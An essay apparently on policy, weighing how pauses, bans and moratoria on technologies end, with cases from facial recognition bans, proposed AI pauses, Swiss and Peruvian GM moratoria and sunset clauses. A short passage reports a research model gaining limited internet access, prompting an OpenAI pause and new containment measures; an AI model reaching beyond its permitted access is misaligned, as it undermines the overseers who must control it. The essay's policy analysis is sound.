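The third row is based on a footnote about American nuclear power, in which Hansen and Tickner write that a de facto moratorium does not count as regulation. But they do count the FDA's reluctance over food irradiation, which is hard to reconcile with that footnote. They also exclude chilling effects, such as when many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated after a small study suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, although health officials kept recommending it. That exclusion is fair in a study of government regulation, but it leaves out much of the harm that false alarms do.

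A good argument for a strict definition is that companies have paid for campaigns to cast doubt on real dangers, and a looser definition would let their complaints count as evidence. Hansen and Tickner are also right that a lack of evidence of harm is different from evidence of safety. Their results help rebut long lists of supposed health scares, since about a third of the scares they checked had some real basis. The results are much less useful for judging how often restrictions are too strict or last too long.

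### What a list of cases can show

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* catalogues technologies that people held back from despite an apparently large incentive. The group had studied three of them: solar geoengineering, nuclear power, and trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines. It listed eleven more as plausible but had not investigated them. These include airships, nuclear explosions for construction, and GM crops and fracking in some countries.

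AI Impacts found the cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then picked promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to find examples of restraint, but it can't show how common restraint is, because nobody was collecting the technologies that people worried about and then built. If all 14 cases are genuine, people would have held back from 70 percent of tempting but worrying technologies if there had only ever been 20 of them, but from 0.7 percent if there had been 2,000.

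One good case is enough to show that something is possible, and a detailed one can suggest how it happened. In 2006, for example, the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering, and the number of papers on it increased more than twentyfold within two years (Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*). This suggests that scientists' disapproval had been holding the research back. To learn how often such disapproval works, researchers would also need cases in which scientists disapproved and the work went ahead anyway.

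Even the three investigated cases may not be good examples of resisted temptation, mainly because Korzekwa is unsure whether anyone in a position to act stood to gain much. Earlier COVID-19 vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned more from them. There may also have been little to gain from fracking in England, if Acha is right about how little gas there is.

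A better estimate would start with every restriction of one kind, such as every chemical a country restricted in a given decade, and track how each one turned out. The FDA's withdrawal figures for 1975 to 1999 come closer to this than the collections of cases do, because they cover every new drug the agency approved in those years and so give a rate for one kind of error.

Restrictions kept too long are harder to count than those lifted too soon, even with a complete list, because few patients take a drug that regulators have held back. To find these errors, someone has to keep testing the restricted technology, as Rowe and Martin did with recombinant DNA.

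## Pauses and bans on AI, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 several governments have restricted particular uses of AI and later ended or replaced the restrictions. No country has passed a law halting development of the most capable systems, though American lawmakers have proposed one. In 2026 two leading companies paused some of their own work.

### Restrictions that have already ended

| Place | Restriction | In force | How it ended |
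|---|---|---|---|
| California | No facial recognition on footage from police body cameras | January 2020 to January 2023 | Expired on a date set in the law |
| Virginia | No facial recognition by local police unless the legislature authorised it | July 2021 to June 2022 | Legislature replaced it with conditions |
| New Orleans | No facial recognition by city police | December 2020 to July 2022 | City council allowed it for violent crimes |
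| Italy | OpenAI barred from processing Italians' personal data | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | OpenAI met the regulator's conditions |

California lawmakers were worried about false matches. In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of 120 of them through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 26 with people in a set of arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the group had used too loose a setting. The ban expired automatically, so nobody had to settle that dispute before it ended. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in 2022, and a bill to restore it stalled in the state Senate in 2023.

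California probably lost very little from its ban, because Axon, the main American maker of police body cameras, had already decided in June 2019, on the advice of its ethics board, not to put facial recognition on them. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare passers-by with a watch list. Axon's voluntary restraint therefore outlasted California's law by almost three years.

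Virginia's legislature set an evidence standard for police use of facial recognition. Since July 2022, police there may use only software that has achieved at least 98 percent "true positives" in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, with little variation between demographic groups. They may not use it to track people live in public, and a match alone is not enough to justify an arrest. The standard is clear, and an outside body does the testing. But the 98 percent figure measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database, not how often it wrongly matches someone who isn't, which is the error that gets innocent people arrested. Software can meet the 98 percent threshold and still make that error often.

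New Orleans made the change because violent crime had risen, not because the software had improved. Politico reported in 2023 that most searches made under the new rules had failed to identify a suspect. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that a private camera network had been sending officers live facial recognition alerts for about two years, which the city's rules did not allow. The council had required regular reports on searches, but these did not disclose the alerts.

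Italy's data protection authority acted much faster. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Within two weeks the authority published a list of conditions, most of them due by 30 April. They included publishing a privacy notice and giving people a way to object to the use of their data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

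A company could meet these conditions in weeks, and an official could check most of them by looking at the website. They did not require proof that ChatGPT was harmless. Lifting the order did not excuse OpenAI's earlier conduct, and the authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed. Ending the order quickly also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. When the authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in January 2025, it replied that European law did not apply to it, and the resulting order was still in force months later.

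Even a four-week halt briefly reduced programmers' output. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks, which may be one reason the loss was so brief.

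These four cases show that governments can end restrictions on AI, but not how often they do. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. Neither ban had an expiry date, and both outlasted California's.

### What would end the proposed pauses

Proposals for a much wider halt include an open letter in 2023, a public statement in 2025 and two bills that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026.

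| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Data center bill, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centers | When Congress passes a law with safeguards |
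| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Development of advanced AI | When a new department is running and has set rules |
| The same bill | Superintelligence | Never |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, organised the letter. In it, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The signatories wanted companies and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter set no maximum length for the pause and named nobody to decide whether the rules were good enough. No leading company stopped.

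The same institute organised the 2025 statement, which replaced the fixed period with two tests. The prohibition would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". A technology can pass one test and fail the other. GM food would probably pass the first, but in much of Europe it would have failed the second for 25 years. Requiring public support is defensible when a technology could change everyone's life, whether or not they choose to use it. But the statement doesn't define how much support is enough, or which scientists count. A few prominent dissenters could prevent a consensus indefinitely, or a government could declare one that hardly existed.

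The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would impose a data center moratorium "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". Ending the moratorium would be almost as hard as repealing a permanent ban, since Congress would have to pass a new law in either case.

### The exit terms of the superintelligence bill

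The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The EU's AI law uses the same number as its threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Casar has said that the bill would not stop all AI and that he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs. But the pause would apply regardless of a system's purpose, so work on a model above the threshold would have to stop even if it was meant for medical research.

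The pause would last until a federal regulator is "up and running" and has set rules and procedures for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Their summary of the bill mentions no expiry date, deadline for the regulator or waiver for urgent work. It describes an expert advisory board but no duty to reconsider the pause if the regulator is late. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

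The gain-of-function pause of 2014 also lasted until officials finished their own rules, which took 38 months. It at least allowed exceptions, and the officials worked for existing agencies, while the Sanders bill would require a new Cabinet department.

The condition could also end the pause too soon, because it requires a working department with clear rules but no evidence that the systems are safe. A president who opposed the law could staff the department quickly and have it write weak rules. One who wanted a permanent halt could leave posts empty. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so under him the pause seems more likely to end too soon than to last too long.

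A separate part of the bill could make the pause permanent for many systems. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and one of the six listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research and to hack into computers, another listed capacity. On that reading, these models would still be illegal after the pause ended. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, but the objection follows from the bill's own words. The sponsors' best answer is that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might bring a banned model back within the law. Removing the ability to do AI research would be difficult, because it depends on the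 same programming and reasoning skills that make a model useful for other things.

The penalties would increase any chilling effect. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A researcher who wasn't sure whether a system had one of the six characteristics would therefore have good reason to stop working on it.

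The bill "faces long odds" in the current Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Casar now wants a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He told a podcast in November that the restriction should last "until we have better control on the situation". Better control could mean better tests, better security or an agreement with China, and a bill would need to specify which.

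### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), the company announced a two-week pause on 18 August in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models and began after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

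OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Some of these measures may have been added after work resumed, so they may not all have been conditions for resuming. But they address the failure that caused the pause, and someone can test whether they work.

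Anthropic delayed training its next model as a precaution. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and attributed it to a decision to require "a higher standard of alignment and security", where alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend. His statement, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives a minimum length for the delay but no way to tell when the standard has been met.

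Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI. The 14-day wait has a clear end, but the end of the other two pauses depends on Anthropic's judgement of its own work. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether Anthropic resumed because it had met its standard or because competitors were catching up.

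Amodei calls the effect of a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI might develop, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Both could be right, because six weeks could lose one company its lead while barely changing when the industry as a whole reaches a given level of capability, especially since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

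The same estimate suggests that the delay would do little harm, because if dangerous capabilities arrive two or three days later, useful ones probably do too. The main benefit would then be better security and alignment for Anthropic's next model, rather than extra time for governments to prepare.

### Would a long pause need more and more coercion?

Bostrom fears that a brief AI moratorium might turn into a permanent ban. Two participants in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI thought such a ban could be very bad. Nora Belrose warned that a global government strong enough to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state" to keep it from failing in the long run.

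The argument depends on the falling cost of training. Suppose a government bans a kind of model that costs $1 billion to train. Only a few companies could break the ban, and inspectors could watch their data centers. If better chips and methods halve the cost each year, it falls to about $1 million after ten years and $1,000 after twenty. The government would then have to watch many thousands of organisations, and eventually ordinary people with ordinary computers. Research might also move to countries that did not enforce the ban.

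Barnett didn't rule out such measures in every case. He accepted that a clearly imminent global AI catastrophe might be worse than a police state, but thought the evidence in 2023 fell well short of showing such a threat.

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger makes the opposing case that regulation often stops progress in one field while the rest of society carries on. His main example is American nuclear power. No reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. In 1973 the government expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has stayed at about 20 percent. None of this required a police state, and although the rules were American, reactors built elsewhere still use designs from before 1970.

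Heninger thinks research rarely moves abroad because innovation depends on a few places with the right people, money and institutions. Other countries find it much easier to copy a technology than to invent it. He also expects a long pause to slow the improvements that make training cheaper, since investors and researchers would go elsewhere. In the example above, if the cost halved every five years instead of every year, it would still be about $62 million after twenty years. A government could enforce that ban by inspecting large data centers and the few companies that make advanced chips.

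Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast training would get cheaper during a pause, which depends on the kind of pause. If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, companies could still sell existing models, buy chips and look for more efficient methods, so costs would keep falling quickly. A halt to all AI research would slow that decline more, but it would also restrict many more people from the start.

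Heninger admits that AI is harder to ban than nuclear power because researchers can work remotely and anyone can copy a finished system. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that a government can sign a treaty and break it. Most of his cases lasted no more than about 50 years, so they are poor evidence about a pause of several centuries.

### Is a long halt bearable?

In *Pause for Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander worries more about what people would lose without AI than about enforcement. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 percent. But without AI, he thinks there is at least a 50 percent chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela", because of engineered diseases, economic stagnation or political decline. He expects technology to prevent these problems if people are allowed to develop it.

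Alexander's figures are a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years. If the yearly risk is constant, the 50 percent risk without AI comes to about 7 percent over ten years and 0.7 percent over one year. If all the disasters are equally bad, and AI that goes well would remove the others, a ten-year pause would reduce the total risk if it cut the danger from AI from 20 percent to below about 14 percent. A one-year pause would need to cut it only to just over 19 percent. Alexander expects the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so the early years would be safer than this calculation assumes. He therefore supports short, carefully designed pauses.

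Heninger thinks 50 percent is far too high. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that engineered diseases have about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Alexander's 50 percent includes impoverishment as well as death. It therefore combines outcomes that people might recover from with ones they couldn't, while his 20 percent covers only destruction.

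Heninger calls a long halt "normal", and his evidence supports that better than it supports the idea that a halt does little harm. He accepts that nuclear regulation probably slowed American growth. Countries that built fewer reactors also burned more coal, and hardly anyone blamed the deaths from air pollution on nuclear regulation. If AI would have sped up the search for new medicines, a 50-year pause could cause enormous losses without anything that looked like a crisis.

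Like the critics of a pause, Heninger expects temporary bans to last, because the coalition that won the ban is still there when it comes up for renewal and the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. The restrictions on facial recognition didn't follow this pattern, but they left companies free to sell the same software to other customers, and police departments still wanted it. A ban on training advanced AI would take away much more of the industry's income. But the industry is far richer than most that governments have restricted, so it could afford a long campaign to have the ban lifted.

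### Do technologies leap ahead after a pause?

Another objection to a pause is that progress might be dangerously fast once the pause ended. If chips kept improving for five years while nobody trained larger models, unused computing power would build up, which researchers call a hardware overhang. Developers could then use it all at once, leaving safety researchers less time to study each new level of capability than if progress had been steady.

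In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger describes searching several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents: cases in which something outside the technology stopped its progress, an important input kept improving, and the technology then caught up with its old trend.

The closest case he found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, record speeds rose very quickly for two years, then stopped just short of the old trend. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so nobody had hurried to fit one with a jet engine.

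Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation needed three technical improvements at the same time. When engineers had all three, progress jumped back to its old trend. Particle accelerators had similar spurts when new designs replaced old ones. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is closer to a policy pause. Manufacturing improved greatly during those years, so an overhang might have made alcohol much cheaper when the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find good price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which suggests that prices didn't fall suddenly.

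He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace. One reason is that AI companies buy so many advanced chips that a pause would slow progress in chips too, whereas demand from builders of record-breaking cars had little effect on jet engine development.

His search is useful evidence that a leap is not inevitable, but it is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Governments seldom ban a technology and then lift the ban completely, so very few of the graphs could have shown such a leap. He also cites recombinant DNA as a ban that gave way to stricter permanent rules, but he mistakes the partial, voluntary halt of 1974 for a ban on all such experiments.

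A short pause in training also differs from his cases because demand for chips would continue. Companies would still need chips to run existing models, and researchers could test new methods on small models. This is consistent with the AI Futures Project's estimate that six weeks without pretraining sets Anthropic back only two or three days, perhaps partly because the company can make up most of the lost time. An overhang is therefore more plausible after the limited pauses that companies have tried than after a halt long and broad enough to shrink the whole industry.

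### The case that lifting too early is worse

Many supporters of a pause accept that it might last too long but think too little restriction would be worse, for the reason Arrow and Fisher gave about irreversible projects. A later government can lift an unnecessary restriction, but if people lose control of superintelligent AI, nobody may be able to impose one. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the Sanders bill, told the Associated Press that on the current path the most likely outcome is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

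The strength of the argument depends on how likely researchers are to learn something during the pause. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. He doubts that companies' plans to use AI for safety research will shorten that time by much. If he is right, a six-month pause would end long before it achieved its purpose, and there would be pressure to lift it well before researchers had the evidence they needed.

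In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are too great to give up. He instead wants laws that slow development, with outside evaluators working inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Amodei also runs a company that would lose a great deal of money in a long pause, though he has supported rules that would cost it something.

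China is the hardest problem for both of them. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, the United States cannot take that long alone without falling behind. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

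Unlike most of the proposals, this plan includes a way to end the pause, but it depends on diplomacy rather than safety. If the talks failed after a year, American companies would resume work knowing little more about alignment than when they stopped. The government would also have to judge when the talks had failed, and companies waiting to resume would have a strong incentive to argue that this had happened.

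## Sunset clauses: restrictions that expire unless renewed

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would last until a new federal department was operating, however long that took. With a sunset clause, it would end on a set date unless Congress voted to keep it. Supporters of the pause, rather than its opponents, would then have to win a vote.

A sunset clause makes a difference when lawmakers disagree or are busy with other things. In a legislature with two chambers, both usually have to agree before a law can change. If one wants to keep a restriction and the other wants to drop it, neither a repeal nor a renewal can pass, so the restriction expires if it has a sunset clause and stays in force if it doesn't.

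| Situation | No sunset clause | Simple majority can renew | Two-thirds must renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers favour the restriction, 60 to 40 | Stays | Stays | Ends |
| The chambers disagree | Stays | Ends | Ends |
| Nobody calls a vote | Stays | Ends | Ends |
| Both chambers oppose the restriction | Ends if someone calls a vote | Ends | Ends |

The simplest sunset clause only sets an expiry date, as the one in California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras did. A legislature can also require an official evaluation before that date, although members can ignore its findings. A stronger clause requires a supermajority for renewal, which lets a minority end the restriction. That requirement would usually have to be in the constitution, because a later legislature could otherwise pass the same restriction again by a simple majority.

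### Switzerland: from five years to twenty-five

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops. It also covered GM farm animals but allowed field trials. The Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a message from the Swiss government to parliament, explains that one purpose was to gather evidence and write rules to protect conventional farms. The campaigners behind the vote mainly wanted Swiss farmers to be able to market their produce as GM-free. Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times.

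| Decision | New end date | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2013 | Time for scientific groundwork |
| 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition; GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
| 2021–22 | December 2025 | Time to decide how to treat gene-edited plants |
| 2025 | December 2030 | More time for a law on gene-edited plants |

The Swiss government used the first years well, commissioning a research programme that ran from 2007 to 2011 and cost 12 million francs, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. Eleven of its 30 projects studied the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries. TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists* reports that the researchers identified no harm to beneficial organisms, microbes or soil fertility.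 They assessed health risks by reviewing existing studies, which Greenpeace criticised as too short and often funded by industry.

The findings came out in August 2012, more than a year before the moratorium was due to expire, but 121 of the 200 members of the lower house had already backed a motion that February to extend it to 2017 (TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians*). Parliament approved the extension in March 2013. By then the government was defending the moratorium on grounds of public opinion and marketing, which evidence of safety did not address. The programme had also found that GM crops offered Swiss farmers only a "modest" economic benefit, and the national farmers' association wanted the extension (Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn’t ready for GM plants*).

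The 2013 extension required the government to write rules for growing GM and conventional crops in the same country. The government proposed some, including special zones for GM crops. In 2017 parliament rejected them by a clear margin, renewed the moratorium and dropped the requirement to write them.

The next extension required the government to submit a draft law on gene-edited plants by mid-2024, which left parliament about 18 months to debate it before the moratorium expired. The government missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to see what the EU would do. The lower house's science committee proposed two more years in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). It held no public consultation because it already knew where the interested groups stood. The government asked for five years instead, and both chambers agreed. The lower house voted 153 to 42 in favor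 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*), and nobody in the upper house voted against (Swissinfo).

The moratorium had democratic support. Of the 116 organisations and authorities that took a position in the 2021 consultation, 80 percent supported an extension, including all 25 cantons that replied. The government's biosafety committee and its farm research institute, Agroscope, opposed it. The universities and scientific academies declined to take sides because, they said, the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. Even a rule requiring a two-thirds majority for renewal would not have ended the moratorium in 2025, since 78 percent of the lower house voted to extend it.

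The moratorium has also cost little. The science committee saw no discernible effect on the Swiss economy, and SECB's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* notes that GM food and feed can still be sold with a permit. The cost could rise if gene editing produces crops that Swiss farmers want, such as varieties that need less spraying. The government's draft law would let them grow such crops after an environmental risk assessment (naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*). When the EU relaxed its rules in June 2026, Swiss supporters and opponents of gene editing both demanded action from their government (Schuller 2026, *Gentech*).

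### Peru: an extension to 2035

Peru had good reason to delay releasing GM organisms. A 1999 law required officials to assess each one before its release, but they lacked the expertise and information to do so, according to an environment ministry report quoted in Delgado's *Balance de la moratoria a los organismos vivos modificados en el Perú* (2021). In 2011 Congress approved a ten-year moratorium by 56 votes to none, with two abstentions. The government planned to use the time to train staff, build up its biosafety infrastructure and survey native biodiversity (MINAM, *X Informe al Congreso 2022*, 2023).

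Eight years later the ministry had a draft of a new biosafety law but had not yet sent it to the other agencies for comment. In October 2020 Congress approved an extension to 31 December 2035, without waiting to see whether officials would be ready by the original expiry date in December 2021. Delgado's independent review of the first nine years came out in January 2021, the month the extension became law.

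The moratorium's stated aims now included promoting family farming (FreshPlaza's *Peru extends ban on the entry of transgenic products until 2035*). Better laboratories can't achieve that aim, so the moratorium would still have a justification even if officials finished all the work planned in 2011. The work has also been slow. The government had 60 days to issue new regulations (Congreso de la República's *Ficha técnica Ley 31111*, 2021) but took almost three years (IICA's *Regulation of Law No. 29811 on the Moratorium*).

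In 2024 Peru's agriculture minister supported a proposal to allow GM cotton and maize, noting that Peruvians already eat GM food. Congress rejected it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Peru remains almost alone globally, again affirming GMO crop rejection until 2035* (2024). Until 2035 anyone who wants to lift the moratorium must win a vote, just as they would if it had no sunset clause. Some farmers have grown GM maize despite the moratorium. Delgado maps maize fields in the northern region of Piura that contained GM plants by 2019.

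### A ban that expires every year

Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering any trial that involves a human embryo with heritable genetic changes. The ban is a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill, so it expires after one budget year unless Congress renews it. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version for 2027, which the House passed in June 2026. That version forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application for such a trial and prevents any such application from taking effect.

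This ban lapses every year unless Congress renews it, but it is hard to end because it is a rider on a bill that funds the whole FDA and the Department of Agriculture. Opponents can't let that bill fail, so they have to get the rider removed, which is much the same task as repealing a permanent ban. When Congress is late with a full budget, its stopgap laws normally carry existing conditions forward. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out, and the full committee soon put it back.

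The yearly renewal also attracts little attention. Newberger and colleagues, specialists in FDA law, wrote that the provision "may represent a step into more prohibitive constraints" but did not mention that it was more than ten years old.

Congress first passed the rider a few months after Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos. But its wording also covers mitochondrial donation, which prevents a group of inherited diseases. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have a little of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. If the mother's mitochondria are faulty, doctors can replace the nuclear DNA in a donor's fertilised egg with the nuclear DNA from hers. The child gets healthy mitochondria from the donor and nearly all its DNA from its parents.

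In February 2016 a panel advising the FDA concluded that trials could be ethical if they began with male embryos, since men do not pass on their mitochondria. The FDA could not act on this advice because the rider had taken effect two months earlier.

Britain chose a licensing system. Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation in 2015, and a regulator decides whether each patient may have it. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight healthy babies to seven women. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16 percent, while disease usually appears at around 80 percent. Doctors still need to follow the children for years to see whether the share stays low.

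The British results allow a rough estimate of the rider's delay cost. Gráinne Gorman and colleagues calculated in 2015 that women at risk of passing on these diseases have about 152 births a year in Britain and 778 in the United States. If American doctors had treated the same proportion of families as Newcastle did, the number of babies born by mid-2025 would have been

8 × 778 / 152 ≈ 41.

The real number would probably have been lower, because American trials might have started later and excluded girls. Some families could also have used a donor's egg, though the mother would then have had no genetic link to her child. Patients have probably lost almost nothing so far from the rider's block on embryo editing, since most specialists think editing embryos is still too dangerous to try. But the rider also stops American doctors from gathering evidence on mitochondrial donation, whereas the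 Swiss moratorium left field trials legal.

### What American states found

The largest test of sunset clauses involved government agencies. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close its licensing boards on set dates unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Common Cause, a citizens' group, campaigned for such laws, and about 35 other states passed them within five years.

Common Cause reported in 1982 that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies. They had closed nearly one in five, changed almost a third and renewed fewer than half without changes. This suggests that an expiry date makes lawmakers act, although many of the agencies that closed were tiny. Colorado's first round of reviews cost about $212,000 and abolished three boards with combined budgets of less than $7,000 a year. The political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that about a third of the states had repealed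 or suspended their sunset laws. Legislators complained about the time and expense of the reviews.

Most of the lobbying came from the trades that the boards regulated. Licensed trades often want to keep their boards because licensing keeps out competitors. Industries affected by a moratorium can lobby for or against renewal. Swiss farmers wanted theirs extended because it supported their GM-free label, but AI companies would have good reason to want a ban on training to expire.

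In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the law professor Jacob Gersen argues that legislatures should normally prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk. They know least about the risk at the beginning, and a second vote lets them use what they have since learned. It also lets them correct an overreaction to a frightening event.

Rebecca Kysar, a tax scholar, is more sceptical. In *Lasting Legislation* (2011) she argues that expiry dates strengthen interest groups, because lawmakers can seek their support again at every renewal. American companies lobbied for decades to keep a tax credit for research, which Congress created in 1981 and extended more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Kysar's evidence comes mostly from tax breaks, whose beneficiaries are few and well organised. People who might benefit from a restricted technology often don't know that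 they would, so they are less likely to lobby when the restriction comes up for renewal.

### When a needed safeguard lapses

A sunset clause can end a rule that has broad support. From 2007 the US government required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists, under an authority due to expire on 28 July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the programme lapsed. Two years later Congress had still not restored it.

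An approaching expiry date also gives lawmakers something to bargain with. In 2017 the Texas Senate's leader held up a bill to renew several agencies, including the state medical board, to force a special session on other matters. Two years later the Texas legislature failed to agree on renewing its plumbing board. The governor kept the board open using emergency powers he had because of a hurricane.

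Whether expiry is the better default depends on the harm that each mistake would do. Suppose the legislature is deadlocked and there is a 20 percent chance that a restriction is still needed. Letting it lapse risks a loss L if it was needed, and keeping it risks a loss K if it wasn't. Expiry is better if

0.2 × L < 0.8 × K,

so L must be less than four times K. GM aubergines would probably pass this test easily, since India could stop selling the seed if something went wrong. A ban on superintelligent AI would fail it if losing control of such a system meant losing control for good. If the chance that the restriction was still needed fell to 1 percent, however, expiry would be better unless L was more than 99 times K.

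A company may also decide to sit out a temporary rule. Suppose a restriction costs a company 10 a year, and the company could avoid it by spending 30 on a safer method. If the restriction will certainly end after two years, waiting costs 20, so the company waits. If the legislature has a probability p of renewing the restriction each time it expires, always for another two years, the expected cost of waiting is

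20 + 20p + 20p² + … = 20 / (1 − p).

This is more than 30 when p is above one-third. Companies will therefore invest in safety if they think renewal is reasonably likely and the safer method would free them from the rule. A fixed six-month pause on training AI gives them much less reason to invest, since a developer could prepare for the day it ended.

### Testing the remedies

Short extensions do not always keep a mistake from lasting long. Congress has renewed the embryo rider one year at a time for over a decade, and in Switzerland the extensions grew from three years to five. A short term guarantees a decision only if the restriction gets a vote of its own, and even then the vote can become routine. Even so, Peru's 14-year extension was worse than a short one would have been, because it let officials put off their unfinished work for longer.

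A short extension could also prevent accidental lapses. A clause might extend a restriction once, for six months, if one chamber had voted to renew it and the other had not yet voted. That would have kept the chemical security programme going past July 2023 and given the Senate time for a full debate. The programme would still have lapsed if the Senate had then failed to vote, but a clause that prevented this as well would make the law permanent.

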